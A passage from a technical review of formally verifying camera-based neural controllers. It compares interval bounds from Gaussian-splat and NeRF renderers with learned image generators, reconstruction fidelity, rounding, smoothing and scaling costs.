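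The published criterion counts a detection as successful if the detector's confidence exceeds a threshold, even if the bounding box is in the wrong place. The threshold is about 0.45 for splats and 0.12 for NeRFs, so a detection with 13% confidence would pass on the NeRF scenes and fail on the splat ones.

### Changing the scene instead of the camera

AbstractRender can also keep the camera still and vary the scene. For NeRFs, Ji and colleagues changed the hue or saturation of every point at once:

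| NeRF scene | Change | Mean gap, bounds | Mean gap, samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bulldozer | hue, 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.14 |
| Bulldozer | saturation, 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| Chair | hue, 0.20 | 0.65 | 0.37 |
| Chair | saturation, 0.50 | 0.76 | 0.52 |
| Drums | hue, 0.20 | 0.63 | 0.62 |
| Drums | saturation, 0.50 | 0.96 | 0.88 |

These bounds are close to the samples except for the chair, whose bounds are noticeably wider for reasons the paper does not discuss. Changing colours is an easier problem than moving the camera because the densities stay the same. The blending weights are therefore known, and each pixel is a fixed weighted sum of the sample colours, so blending does not loosen the bounds.

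The splat test again uses the pair of roadside trees. When their position or opacity varies, the mean gaps are 1.6 to 2.5 times the sampled ones. Moving a Gaussian changes how much light it blocks at each pixel and can change the depth order, so the weights are no longer fixed. At the larger of the two ranges tested, the maximum gap is 1.73 for both kinds of change, while no sampled gap exceeds 1.43.

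The tree experiments make better use of a 3D model than the hue experiments. Shifting every colour in a scene has nearly the same effect as shifting the colours of the rendered image, which earlier verification methods for flat images covered. Moving a tree reveals what was behind it, information that a flat image does not contain.

In their introduction, Ji and colleagues suggest that the tool can certify a classifier "across camera viewpoints and scene variations". None of the certification experiments varies the scene, which would widen the image bounds, so it is unclear how many partitions could still be certified.

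### From single images to a control loop

In their conference slides, Ji and colleagues call the system they certify an "open loop vision pipeline". The network's output does not affect how the camera moves.

In a closed loop, a single uncertified partition could matter more than it does in the tables above. If the vehicle might pass through a pose where the error bound fails, the verifier must allow for a wide range of commands at that step, and every later step starts from a larger set of possible states. Ji and colleagues leave certifying visual control to future work.

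As of October 2026, no published closed-loop proof appears to use a splat or NeRF scene as the camera. Akinwande and colleagues, writing in September 2026, call the verification of vision-based control "largely open", and their survey of models that stand in for the camera includes neither kind of scene. Several recent projects supply part of what such a proof would need:

- *GSWorld* (2025) runs robot manipulation in a closed loop on splat scenes. It is a simulator, so it tests individual runs and does not bound a set of them.
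- *PolyMerge* (2026) aims at provably safe navigation in splat scenes, but uses the splats as obstacles. It turns each Gaussian into a solid ellipsoid that ends one standard deviation from the centre, where the density is still 61% of its peak. The safety condition concerns the robot's distance from these shapes, not the pictures a network would receive.
- Ladner (2026), in *Perception with Guarantees*, computes formal bounds on a camera's pose and tests them on synthetic and real data. A controller could use such bounds, but the guarantee covers only the pose.

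The closed-loop results of 2026 use other camera models. Akinwande and colleagues use a learned generator to verify an emergency braking system. With greyscale images, an earlier verifier left 38% of the starting states undecided, and their procedure decides all of them. It also decides more than 80% with colour images, a case nobody had verified before. *Learning Vision-Based Neural Network Controllers with Semi-Probabilistic Safety Guarantees* (Ma and Wu, 2026) trains controllers for landing, lane following and drone flight to satisfy a partly statistical guarantee, and tests them in three simulators and on a physical miniature track.

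Geng and colleagues' rule for splitting the range of starting states could carry over to rendered scenes. They found that the camera model causes most of the looseness in their closed-loop bounds. When the bounds for a piece of the range are loose, they simulate a few runs and split the piece along the state variable that most changes the controller's actions. On the CartPole balancing problem, this left 8.18% of starting states undecided, compared with 21.88% when halving every variable within the same time limit. The splitting rule needs only simulated images from a few states, which a splat or NeRF renderer can also provide.

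## How closely the scene models match real camera images

AbstractRender's bounds contain every image that the renderer can produce from a range of poses, but a vehicle's network receives its images from a camera. Ji and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis is correct only if the reconstructed scene accurately represents reality, and they measure how well each scene reproduces its reference images. Habeeb and colleagues drew their road scenes in Blender, so there are no photographs to check them against.

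### Three measures of image quality

The most common measure is the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), in decibels. With colours between 0 and 1, it depends only on the mean squared error (MSE) over all pixels and colour channels:

PSNR = −10 · log₁₀(MSE)

The root-mean-square (RMS) error is 10^(−PSNR/20). A PSNR of 20 dB means an RMS error of 0.1, and each additional 6 dB roughly halves it.

PSNR ignores how errors are arranged. The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares the average brightness, contrast and pattern of two images in small windows. It is 1 for identical images and close to 0 if the patterns are unrelated. Suppose a patch of grass has an average brightness of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.1. One model reproduces every blade correctly but makes the whole patch 0.1 too bright. Another renders the patch with a uniform brightness of 0.5. Both have a PSNR of 20 dB, but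 the SSIM is about 0.98 for the first and 0.08 for the second.

Learned perceptual image patch similarity (LPIPS) runs both images through a pretrained image network and compares the network's internal activations. Identical images score 0, so lower is better.

### Reconstruction quality of the verified scenes

Ji and colleagues give all three measures for each scene:

| Scene | PSNR, splats | SSIM, splats | LPIPS, splats | PSNR, NeRF | SSIM, NeRF | LPIPS, NeRF |
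|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bulldozer | 25.60 | 0.95 | 0.07 | 21.38 | 0.81 | 0.19 |
| Chair | 22.98 | 0.94 | 0.08 | 22.56 | 0.89 | 0.11 |
| Drums | 21.19 | 0.89 | 0.10 | 19.46 | 0.81 | 0.23 |
| Pine trees | 31.06 | 0.97 | 0.06 | 22.41 | 0.79 | 0.20 |
| Airport | 18.83 | 0.84 | 0.33 | 20.83 | 0.72 | 0.22 |
| Garden | 18.74 | 0.37 | 0.32 | 22.15 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Airplane | 28.05 | 0.95 | 0.11 | 22.89 | 0.70 | 0.26 |
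| Truck | 24.70 | 0.94 | 0.09 | 23.53 | 0.75 | 0.19 |
| Car | 26.98 | 0.93 | 0.10 | 20.75 | 0.69 | 0.27 |

The garden is the only scene described as real-world. The pine trees come from a mesh and the airport from a simulator, so their scores measure how closely one computer model matches another. Only the garden's scores are evidence about real cameras, and it has the lowest splat PSNR and by far the lowest splat SSIM.

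Splats can match real scenes much more closely than the verified garden does. In *Volumetrically Consistent 3D Gaussian Rasterization*, Talegaonkar, Belhe and colleagues measured an average PSNR of 27.52 dB and an SSIM of 0.813 for ordinary splats on Mip-NeRF360, a standard set of real scenes that includes a garden, probably the same one. The verified garden's RMS error is almost three times the error implied by that average PSNR. The verified garden has 524,407 Gaussians, which is few compared with Kerbl and colleagues' scenes, and each Gaussian has one fixed colour, but the published figures do not show how much either of these contributes to the error.

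In the table, the NeRF has the lower SSIM in eight of the nine scenes, which also suggests that blurring is one reason for the tighter NeRF bounds. Part of the NeRFs' advantage in precision may therefore come from reproducing the scenes less faithfully.

### Comparing the error with the width of the bounds

For the splat garden, a PSNR of 18.74 dB means an RMS error of 0.116 per colour channel, or about 29 steps on the usual 0 to 255 scale. Over three channels, this is a colour distance of 0.20, in the same units as the mean pixel gap.

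When the camera moves by 0.5 metres, the mean gap between the splat garden's bounds is 0.53, while the sampled images span 0.34. The bounds are therefore about 0.19 wider than the sampled range, a margin of roughly 0.1 at each end. A typical reconstruction error is 0.20, twice that margin, so many pixels of a real photograph could fall outside the bounds. For the splat pine trees and a 2-metre movement, the margin is also about 0.1 at each end, but the typical error is 0.05, so most pixels of a reference image would probably fall within the bounds.

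These comparisons use averages, and Ji and colleagues do not give the resolution at which they measured PSNR. Shrinking a photograph to the 100 × 100 pixels of the garden run averages out blades of grass, which could reduce the error. Even so, the margin is accidental, and a better verifier would remove it. The garden's NeRF bounds have a mean gap of 0.37, which leaves a margin of less than 0.02 at each end, smaller than the typical NeRF error of 0.14.

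### Learned generators on the same scale

Geng and colleagues measured the mean squared error of two kinds of generator on test images from simulators. Converted to PSNR, their results are:

| Control problem | GAN with latents | Generator without latents |
|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 15.6 dB | 27.2 dB |
| MountainCar | 13.2 dB | 25.4 dB |
| Pendulum | 21.2 dB | 31.0 dB |
| Braking in CARLA | 16.0 dB | 21.0 dB |

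The generators without latents score between 21 and 31 dB, about the same as most of the splat scenes, but their task is much easier. They produce small greyscale images, and the first three problems show little more than a moving shape on a plain background. The score is lowest for the braking system, the only driving scene of the four.

The same experiments show that PSNR can be a poor guide to how a controller will behave. For MountainCar, Geng and colleagues also trained a generator without the penalty for changing the controller's commands. Its PSNR was slightly better, at 26.4 dB, but its trajectories deviated from the true ones by 3.05% of the state range, compared with 0.07% with the penalty. The controller reacts to only some of the pixels, so a small error in those affects its commands more than a large error elsewhere.

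Standard splat and NeRF training has no such penalty, so the scene can be reused for any controller, but training does not prioritize accuracy where a particular controller is most sensitive. Too strong a penalty makes the images less accurate. When Geng and colleagues raised its weight to a thousand times their chosen value, the image error grew several times over, and they describe the result as fitting the controller rather than the camera.

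### Approximations within splatting

Some of a splat scene's error comes from the rendering formula. A physically based renderer would add up the density along each line of sight. If the total is τ, the share of light blocked is 1 − exp(−τ). Talegaonkar and colleagues list three shortcuts that splatting takes instead:

- It replaces exp(−τ) by 1 − τ, which is accurate only for nearly transparent blobs.
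- It ignores the way the front of a blob hides its own back.
- It flattens perspective around the centre of each blob, which distorts the blob's outline farther out.

Splatting also assumes that blobs do not overlap, and fast renderers use one depth order for all the pixels in a tile.

The first two shortcuts make solid objects hard to represent. Take a dense blob with τ = 5 along the line through its centre. It should block 99% of the light at the centre, 95% at one standard deviation from it and 49% at two. A splat with the same opacity at its centre blocks 99%, 60% and 13% at those points. The true blob looks like a solid disc with a fairly sharp edge, while the splat looks like a smudge. Stretching a splat along the line of sight also doesn't make it more opaque, although a greater depth of the same material would block more light.

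Talegaonkar and colleagues replaced the splat opacities with the physically based ones. On a test picture of plain shapes, LPIPS improved from 0.027 to 0.005. The effect was small on photographs of real scenes. For Mip-NeRF360, LPIPS improved from 0.222 to 0.209, SSIM stayed at 0.813, and PSNR fell from 27.52 to 27.30 dB. Training apparently compensates for most of the shortcuts by arranging the splats differently, so the shortcuts are unlikely to be the main reason for the poor match in the garden.

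None of this affects soundness, but training adjusts the splats to match the photographs only from the viewpoints where they were taken. A verified pose range may include viewpoints far from any photograph, where this compensation may fail and the published scores may be too optimistic.

### What wider parameter ranges could cover

Abstract rendering accepts a range of scenes as well as a range of poses. If the real scene differs from the model in a known way, a wide enough range of scenes can include the real one.

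Overall brightness is easy to model. Multiplying every splat's colour by one shared factor between, say, 0.7 and 1.3 gives a linear set of scenes, as the theorem requires, and the bounds can then reflect that everything brightens together. A shared offset can similarly cover uncertainty in a parked car's position. Ji and colleagues also include the focal length and image centre among the camera's parameters, so the formulation allows for small calibration errors.

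View-dependent colour is missing only from the splat scenes. A verifier could give each shiny splat a colour range wide enough for every direction in the pose range. It could handle moving shadows and fog in the same way, because they also change the colour that reaches the camera from each surface. This approach would make the bounds very loose. A splat scene stores a shadow as a group of dark splats on the ground. To let the shadow move, the verifier would have to give every splat it might reach a range from shade to full sun, and the bounds would then include images with shade and sun scattered at random.

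Other effects arise inside the camera:

- **Sensor noise.** If the noise never exceeds ε, adding ε at both ends of each pixel's interval covers it. Electronic noise has no strict limit, so in practice ε covers it only with some probability.
- **Motion blur.** A blurred pixel is an average of the colours seen during the exposure. If the pose range includes the camera's whole path during that time, the average already lies within the bounds.
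- **Rolling shutter.** Many cameras record the rows of an image one after another, from slightly different poses. Interval images bound each pixel separately, so they contain these mixed images too.
- **Lens distortion.** Straight lines come out curved, which no scene parameter can reproduce. The rendering formula would need an additional step.

Widening the parameter ranges does not account for things missing from the scene model. A missing truck, for example, has no position or colour to vary. If engineers add a model of one truck and let its opacity range from 0 to 1, the proof covers the road with and without that truck, but not with a bus. The proof also leaves out raindrops on the lens and a thin wire that the reconstruction missed, unless engineers model them too.

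### From simulation to a test track

Habeeb and colleagues cite track tests by Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020), reported in *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, as evidence that simulated behaviour transfers well to reality. In these tests, 62.5% of the behaviours that were unsafe in simulation were also unsafe on the track, and 93.3% of those that were safe in simulation were also safe on the track.

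In the tests, a self-driving Lincoln turned right at a junction while a pedestrian crossed, hesitated and walked on. The simulator contained a detailed mesh of the test site, built from laser scans and textured with photographs. Fremont and colleagues simulated 1,294 variations and repeated seven of them on the track with a pedestrian dummy, in 23 runs. A run counted as unsafe if the centre of the car came within 2.5 metres of the pedestrian.

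The percentages refer to these track runs. Two of the chosen tests were unsafe in simulation, and five of the eight track runs for those tests were unsafe, including one collision. The other five tests were safe in simulation, and 14 of their 15 track runs were safe. Even if the runs were independent, 14 out of 15 would be consistent with a true rate of safe runs from about 68% to almost 100%.

The study is also weak evidence about camera images, because the car detected obstacles with LiDAR. Fremont and colleagues attribute only one of the six unsafe runs to a perception failure, in which the software stopped detecting the pedestrian for at least a second. They attribute four to poor planning and one to a wrong prediction of where the pedestrian would go.

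The researchers are more cautious about their results than the citation suggests. For four runs, they compared the car's real path with new simulations of the same run, using the Skorokhod distance, which is the largest deviation between two timed paths when one metre counts the same as one second. A proven limit on this distance would let a guarantee carry over from simulation to reality. With a limit of 1 metre, for example, a simulated clearance of 3.5 metres would imply a real clearance of roughly 2.5 metres.

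The measured distances were between 5 and 11, compared with 1 to 4 between repeated simulations. The simulated clearance would therefore have to be at least 7.5 metres, but it was below 6 metres in all seven chosen tests. Fremont and colleagues conclude that their simulator is "not yet accurate enough" to derive guarantees about the real car. The study supports using simulation to find failures worth testing, as Habeeb and colleagues' collision search does, but it does not support applying proofs about a synthetic scene to real roads.

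### One scene, one camera

Cai and colleagues dismiss explicit camera models as unsuitable for complex scenarios, citing AIRVERIF as an example. The criticism was fair to AIRVERIF but no longer applies to explicit camera models in general, because CAMVERIF has processed models of London and abstract rendering works on scenes reconstructed from photographs.

A related objection, which is harder to answer, is that each of these proofs covers one place, in one state, seen by one camera. A generator trained on pictures from many days can represent sun, rain and dusk with a few latent inputs. An explicit model needs either a new scene for each condition or parameter ranges that loosen the bounds. A delivery van that drives all over a city would need an unmanageable number of scenes.

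The objection matters less for a warehouse robot or an aircraft at a single airport, where the proof may need only one scene. An explicit scene also makes it easier to see what a proof covers, because an engineer can open the model and check whether it includes the new loading ramp, which isn't possible with a GAN's latents. The GAN may omit views that occur in reality, as the recall metric showed on the taxiway, and it may invent others. In Geng and colleagues' braking system, the GAN's latents changed parts of the background irrelevant to the controller, which enlarged the set of images for no benefit.

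Akinwande and colleagues use physically grounded latents to try to combine the strengths of both approaches. In their model, the vehicle's state determines the geometry of the image, and the latents control its appearance. The model reproduces unseen images more faithfully than GANs with up to 130 times as many parameters. The latents rescale and shift whole channels of the image, so they probably represent an overall change in lighting better than a shadow that moves across the road.

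The claim that generators capture real-world variation has mostly not been demonstrated yet. Akinwande and colleagues train on simulated images, as do Katz, Geng and their colleagues. A generator trained this way learns rain as the simulator renders it, and any difference from real rain carries over into the proof.

### Using a measured error in a proof

PSNR cannot serve as an error bound because it measures average error. The splat garden's RMS error of 0.116 allows up to a quarter of the colour values to be wrong by 0.23, or up to one in 25 to be wrong by 0.58. A proof would need a limit δ on the error in every colour value. The verifier could then widen each pixel's interval by δ at both ends before passing the image to the network. None of the mesh, splat or NeRF proofs described here includes such a limit, and Ji and colleagues leave inaccurate scenes to future work.

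A finite set of photographs cannot establish δ with certainty, but it can provide a statistical limit. The conformal bound for CartPole, MountainCar and Pendulum uses a measured error in a proof, although it relates generated images to a simulator. The same method could work for a splat scene. Engineers would take photographs from random poses, record the smallest δ at which the widened bounds contain each photograph, and derive a 95% limit from these values. The limit would apply only to new photographs from the same distribution of poses and conditions, so photographs taken on a sunny afternoon would provide no limit for the same place at night.

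To address this change of conditions, Peper and colleagues build an abstract model of perception from recorded runs in one environment and prove a safety guarantee for it. They then use runs from a new environment to check whether the guarantee still holds there. Their method treats the camera and the perception network as a black box, so it needs no scene model, but it needs recorded runs from each new environment.

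## What each method proves and what it costs

The methods can't be ranked by run time alone because they produce different kinds of results, such as a proof that an aircraft stays on a runway or a bound on the colours of one image. The table below therefore gives the scope of each result and the computation it took. The last row covers a sampling method from *Discovering Closed-Loop Failures of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (Chakraborty and Bansal, 2022), which estimates a system's unsafe states from simulator images at the points of a grid. The AbstractRender row covers only the experiments that include a network.

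| Method | Images covered | Guarantee | Pose dimensions | Scene | Scope | Run time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxiing GAN | generator output for all latents within ±0.8 | sound for the generator | 2 | 200 m of runway | closed loop, unlimited time | not reported |
| Generator without latents | one generated image per state | sound for the generator | 2 | three control problems and a road | closed loop, 20 steps | time limit of 400 or 800 s |
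| NNLander-VeriF | drawings of two runway edges | sound, apart from pixel thresholds | 3 | 2 lines | closed loop, 2 s of flight | up to 2 h per graph, plus 76 s per cube |
| Moving cut-outs | blends of rotated and shifted cut-outs | sound for the blending formula | 1 or 2 | up to 2 moving parts | closed loop, several steps | up to 26 s per image bound |
| AIRVERIF | every image of a mesh | exact verdict | 3, no rotation | up to 786 edges | closed loop, 9.5 m | 1 to 45 min |
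| CAMVERIF | interval images of a mesh | exact verdict if it finishes | 3, no rotation | up to 95,850 edges | closed loop, up to 10.5 m | 2 min to 76 h |
| AbstractSplat | interval images of splats | sound for the rendering formula | 1 to 6 | up to 878,217 Gaussians | images only | 35 s to 138 min |
| AbstractRender | interval images of splats or a NeRF | sound for the formula and the network | 1 | up to 51,316 Gaussians | single images with a network | 53 min to 19 h |
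| Simulator-based reachability | one image per grid point | approximate | 3 | a simulated runway, scanned offices | closed loop | 6.5 h and 6.5 days |

The closed-loop proofs on explicit scenes either don't allow the camera to turn or use scenes with only a few lines or shapes. AbstractSplat and AbstractRender allow a turning camera in a detailed scene, but they analyze only the image or the network's output for it, not the closed loop.

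Generators take much less computation to bound than splat scenes. The one that Geng and colleagues trained without latents has about 31,000 weights, judging by the layer sizes they give. AbstractRender's splat airplane scene has about 670,000 parameters, 13 for each of its 51,316 Gaussians, covering position, shape, opacity and colour. Geng's verifier takes about 0.65 seconds to propagate a box of states through 20 steps of generator, controller and motion, or about 0.03 seconds per step. AbstractRender takes about 1.1 seconds to bound one partition of the circle around the airplane, including the classifier's scores. Part of the difference in time comes from the classifier, which is far larger than Geng's four-layer controller, and the hardware may differ too.

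### What separate experiments can show

No published study appears to apply both a learned generator and sound bounds on a renderer to the same controller. The closest comparisons use a renderer only to produce sample images. Katz et al. and Geng et al. each ran their controllers on both simulator images and generated ones. These tests measure how well the generator substitutes for the simulator in the tested states, but they do not show whether bounds on the simulator's renderer would have certified more starting states.

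Separate experiments can show that a method finishes on a scene of a given size, and how wide its bounds are compared with the spread of samples from the same model. They can also isolate the effect of a design choice if one team changes only that choice. For example, on Geng and colleagues' four controllers, the computed range of the safety margin was 1.9 to 69 times wider using a generator with latents than using one without.

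Verifiers certified 85% of the successful CartPole cells with a generator and 74.5% of the partitions around the splat airplane. These figures cannot show which approach proves more for the same effort, because they come from different networks, properties and scenes.

### Two sound proofs about different images

Verification with a geometric camera model and verification with a GAN can each be sound for the model used. In a summary table, Mitra and colleagues list geometric camera models under deterministic environments and GANs under stochastic ones, but they classify the system-level guarantees of both as non-probabilistic. The main difference is therefore which images each model contains.

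Chakraborty and Bansal, for example, found a failure with the same aircraft, runway and steering rule that Katz used. When the aircraft started 110 metres along the runway, to the right of the centreline, the network could mistake a side marking for the centreline and steer the aircraft off the runway. The aircraft taxied correctly after they covered the marking with a runway-coloured patch, and also at night, when the marking was too dark to see.

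Katz and colleagues trained their generator on images of a stretch that begins about 300 metres down the runway. If both papers measure from the same end, its training images did not include the place where this failure occurs. The proof can be sound for the generator and still not cover the marking. A splat scene reconstructed from daytime photographs of the whole runway would probably include the marking, but not the runway's appearance at night.

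The controller that Katz and colleagues verified would not necessarily fail there, because it is a fully connected network and Chakraborty and Bansal describe a convolutional one.

### Rounding errors

A theorem about real numbers may not hold for a program that rounds. Graphics cards commonly use 32-bit numbers, which have a relative rounding error of at most about 6 × 10⁻⁸ per operation. A pine-tree tile contains about 5,000 Gaussians, and adding 5,000 positive terms gives a worst-case relative error of about 0.0003. That is less than a tenth of one step on the 0 to 255 colour scale, so widening each colour bound by 0.001 would more than cover the error in this sum.

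Rounding can cause larger errors where the program makes a yes-or-no decision, such as whether one Gaussian is nearer than another. In the airport scene of Li, Ji and colleagues, one camera coordinate is −2,914.7. Neighbouring 32-bit floating-point numbers of that size are about 0.00024 apart, or a quarter of a millimetre if the unit is a metre. Rounding could erase or reverse a smaller difference in depth, and the computed bounds could then exclude the colour that exact arithmetic gives.

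The network on the vehicle also rounds, so its result can depend on the order in which it adds numbers. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, adding 100,000,000 and −100,000,000 and then 1 gives 1. Adding −100,000,000 and 1 first gives −100,000,000, because the 1 is lost to rounding, and adding 100,000,000 then gives 0. A drone's processor may add the terms of a layer in a different order from the verifier's graphics card.

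Rounding the verifier's bounds outward covers only the verifier's own rounding errors. A rigorous proof would also require a safety margin larger than any rounding error in the deployed network. For a classifier, this means certifying a partition only if the correct class's score exceeds every other class's score by more than that margin.

### The verified renderer and the one in use

Engineers who train or test a controller on rendered images usually want a fast renderer, which may not follow the verified formula exactly. For example, splatting software commonly adds a constant of about 0.3 to both diagonal entries of each footprint's covariance so that tiny splats don't disappear between pixels, but AbstractSplat's published algorithm doesn't include this step.

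For a round splat with a standard deviation of 0.2 pixels, adding the constant 0.3 raises the variance from 0.04 to 0.34. Half a pixel from the centre, the splat's density rises from 4% to 69% of its peak. Bounds that are sound for the formula without the constant can therefore exclude the colour that the software draws.

Neural radiance fields have a similar problem with sample spacing. If the verified renderer places 64 samples along a 6-metre ray, they are 9.4 cm apart. A post 5 cm thick can fall between two samples and be missing from both the image and its bounds, though a renderer with four times as many samples would draw it.

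Such a mismatch also weakens the evidence of fidelity. If engineers compare photographs with images from the fast renderer, the score does not measure how closely the images inside the verified bounds match the photographs. They can avoid this by comparing the photographs with images rendered from the verified formula, even if it is too slow for training.

### A false alarm from two pixels

The correlations lost in an interval image can make a proof fail even if the bounds on every pixel are exact. Suppose a robot follows a bright line on a dark floor, using a camera with two pixels. As the robot drifts sideways, its position x goes from 0 to 1 and the line moves gradually from the first pixel to the second:

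p₁ = 1 − x,  p₂ = x

The controller stops the robot unless the following score is positive:

score = p₁ + p₂ − 0.5

The true score is 0.5 at every position, so the robot never stops. But each pixel ranges from 0 to 1, so the interval image also includes a picture where both pixels are dark. The computed score therefore lies between −0.5 and 1.5, and the verifier cannot rule out a stop.

Joining the generator to the controller can avoid this false alarm, because the verifier then has both pixels as functions of x. Substituting them into the score gives (1 − x) + x − 0.5 = 0.5 for every x. In a real generator, the functions are more complicated and their linear bounds are not exact, but the bounds still preserve much of the relation between the pixels.

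Splitting the range into three equal pieces is also enough to prove that the robot keeps moving, because the interval bounds put the score between 0.5 − w and 0.5 + w on a piece of width w.

Geng and colleagues' experiments give some idea of how much precision this kind of loss can cost. They analysed the same generators and controllers with plain interval arithmetic and with three methods that keep linear relations. This table gives the average width of the computed range for the safety margin, with the time per box of starting states in brackets:

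| | Interval arithmetic | Forward and backward linear bounds | Backward CROWN | Star sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 0.695 (0.07 s) | 0.013 (0.81 s) | 0.010 (53 s) | 0.010 (894 s) |
| MountainCar | 0.315 (0.08 s) | 0.171 (1.11 s) | 0.143 (71 s) | 0.161 (767 s) |
| Pendulum | 1.533 (0.10 s) | 0.847 (1.07 s) | 0.545 (74 s) | 0.571 (373 s) |
| Braking | 1.960 (0.13 s) | 0.624 (1.85 s) | 0.231 (98 s) | 0.205 (149 s) |

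Interval arithmetic gives a range 53 times as wide as the forward and backward linear bounds for CartPole, but only about twice as wide for MountainCar and Pendulum. An interval image alone would probably widen the range less, because interval arithmetic also discards relations inside the generator and the controller. AbstractRender discards relations only at the image and uses linear bounds before and after it.

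### Passing linear bounds to the network

AbstractSplat and AbstractRender compute linear bounds on each pixel as functions of the camera pose, then reduce them to an interval. They could pass the linear functions to the network instead. CROWN already works backward from the network's output to a linear expression in the pixels. To get a lower bound on the output, the verifier would replace each pixel with a positive weight by its lower linear bound, and each pixel with a negative weight by its upper linear bound. The result is a linear function of the pose, whose minimum over the pose range is easy to find.

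Passing on the linear bounds would need little extra storage. With six pose variables, each channel value needs two bounds with seven coefficients each, which comes to about 100,000 numbers for a 49 × 49 colour image. Ji and colleagues' definition of an abstract image also allows linear bounds, so this would fit their framework.

How much this helps depends on how closely the lines follow the true pixel values. If each line in the two-pixel example is 0.05 away from the true pixel value, the score lies between 0.4 and 0.6, and the false alarm disappears. If each line is 0.3 away, the lower bound on the score is −0.1 and the false alarm returns. The splat bounds in the airport and garden scenes are so loose that linear functions might not help much without further splitting.

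Sharp edges are a harder case. Suppose the line on the floor jumps from the first pixel to the second at x = 0.5, as it would in a mesh renderer that doesn't blend colours along edges. One pixel is always bright, so the true score is still 0.5. But the first pixel is dark just after the jump and the second is dark just before it, so any linear lower bound on either pixel must be at most 0 at x = 0.5. The two bounds add up to at most 0 there, which means the lower bound on the score is at best −0.5, the same as for the interval image.

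Splitting the range into thirds no longer works either, because the jump still lies inside the middle piece. The cut has to fall exactly where the image changes, as the borders of AIRVERIF's image-invariant regions do. Li, Ji and colleagues suggest that their method could also handle CAMVERIF's mesh renderer, since its steps use the same basic operations. Judging by the example, passing on linear bounds would help less with a mesh than with splats, which have soft edges.

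### The cost of adding pose dimensions

The certification of the splat airplane cuts one angle into pieces of 0.0001 radians and takes about 1.1 seconds for each piece. For a moving vehicle, more than one angle is uncertain. Suppose its heading, pitch and roll are each known to within ±0.01 radians (about half a degree), and each position coordinate to within ±10 cm. Cutting the angles into pieces of 0.0001 radians gives 200 pieces per angle. At the airplane's distance of 40 metres, one angular piece moves the camera by 4 mm, and cutting the position range into 4 mm pieces gives 50 per axis.

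| Uncertain quantities | Pieces | Time at 1.1 s each |
|---|---|---|
| Heading | 200 | 4 min |
| Heading and pitch | 40,000 | 12 h |
| All three angles | 8 million | 100 days |
| Three angles and sideways position | 400 million | 14 years |
| Three angles, sideways position and height | 20 billion | 700 years |
| All six dimensions | 1 trillion | 35,000 years |

Even with only the heading uncertain, 20 steps of a closed-loop proof would take over an hour if the range stayed the same size.

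These times are rough estimates. They are based on the optimistic assumption that a piece that varies in six dimensions gives bounds as tight as one that varies in a single angle. They are also based on the pessimistic assumption that every piece has to be equally small, though a larger piece may be enough where the network's output is clear.

AbstractSplat can bound all six dimensions in one run, but the bounds are loose. For one view of the OpenStreetMap scene, position perturbations of 0.02 metres and rotation perturbations of 0.002 radians give a mean pixel gap of 1.19. Halving both reduces the gap to 0.69, compared with 0.04 by sampling. Each run takes about 145 seconds, so covering the larger range with pieces of the smaller size would take 64 runs, or about two and a half hours. Halving the pieces again would take 4,096 runs, or almost a week.

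Choosing carefully where to split can avoid most of this work. In Geng and colleagues' four-dimensional CartPole problem, cutting each dimension to the smallest permitted width would give 64⁴ cells, or about 17 million. Verifying every cell at 0.68 seconds each would take more than four months. Their adaptive method decided most of the starting set in 800 seconds, enough for about 1,200 verifier calls.

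Geng and colleagues choose the cells by first simulating 1,000 runs and fitting a statistical model that predicts the safety margin for any starting state. The method starts with the cells that seem likely to certify the most volume and skips verifier calls where the prediction is too uncertain. A wrong prediction can waste time but cannot make the proof unsound, because every verdict comes from the verifier.

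### Camera-motion smoothing

Sampling does not require bounds on the renderer. In 2022, Hu and colleagues introduced camera-motion smoothing, which uses a general technique called randomised smoothing. The method shifts the camera at random many times, runs the network on the image from each pose, and takes the most common answer.

The benefit is that a small change in the true pose cannot change the vote by much. Suppose the random shifts are sideways and follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of σ. If the winning class has a probability of at least p, above one half, it stays the winner as long as the camera moves sideways by less than

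σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. With σ = 1 cm and p = 0.9, for example, the certified distance is 1.28 cm.

Engineers have to estimate p from samples. If 1,000 sampled images all receive the same class, p is at least 0.993 with 99.9% confidence, and the certified distance is about 2.5 cm. If 10,000 images all receive the same class, the certified distance rises only to 3.2 cm. A larger σ would extend it further, but the images would then come from more varied poses, and the network would give them the same class less often.

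Each additional pose dimension multiplies the number of partitions, but not the number of samples needed for one certificate. Rotations need a more careful formula because turns about different axes cannot just be added together.

The guarantee is weaker than AbstractRender's because it holds with a stated confidence, not with certainty, and applies to the vote rather than the original network. A vehicle that relied on it would have to run the vote while operating, which requires images from poses the camera does not occupy. According to Ji and colleagues, the method depends on a dense cloud of 3D points and certifies only narrow ranges of poses. They report that the 2024 version saves computation by dividing up the pose space and applying the smoothing to the images, but that its bounds are still conservative and cover only modest movements.

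### Reachability from simulator queries

Chakraborty and Bansal study the closed loop by sampling. They place a grid over the vehicle's states, render one simulator image at each grid point, and record the controller's command, which determines where the vehicle goes next. They then work backward from the unsafe states to find all the states that lead to them.

The calculation uses a safety margin l(s), which for the taxiing aircraft can be the distance to the edge of the runway. It is positive on the runway and negative off it. The value V(s) is the smallest margin that the aircraft reaches from state s onward. In a simplified form with separate time steps, the rule is

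V(s) = min( l(s), V(next state) )

The runway edge is 10 metres from the centreline, so an aircraft 8 metres from the centreline has a margin of 2 metres. If its next state has a value of −0.5, then its current value, V(s), is also −0.5, and the aircraft will leave the runway. Chakraborty and Bansal solve the continuous-time version of this rule, a Hamilton–Jacobi equation, with standard numerical software.

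For the aircraft, they used 101 grid points for each of three variables: the sideways position, the distance along the runway and the heading. The whole analysis took about 6.5 hours, or 23 milliseconds per grid point. They estimate that simulating a full run from every grid point would take 67.5 days, because such runs render images of similar states again and again. (The paper gives the number of starting points as about 10⁵, but 67.5 days at 6 seconds per run corresponds to almost a million, which matches the grid.)

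Random simulation can find a single failure faster than the grid analysis. Chakraborty and Bansal needed an average of 145 random runs to find the runway-marking failure, which takes about 15 minutes at 6 seconds per run. The grid analysis takes longer but maps all the states it classifies as unsafe. In the map, the unsafe region was larger on the right side of the runway, where the camera on the right wing sees less of the runway.

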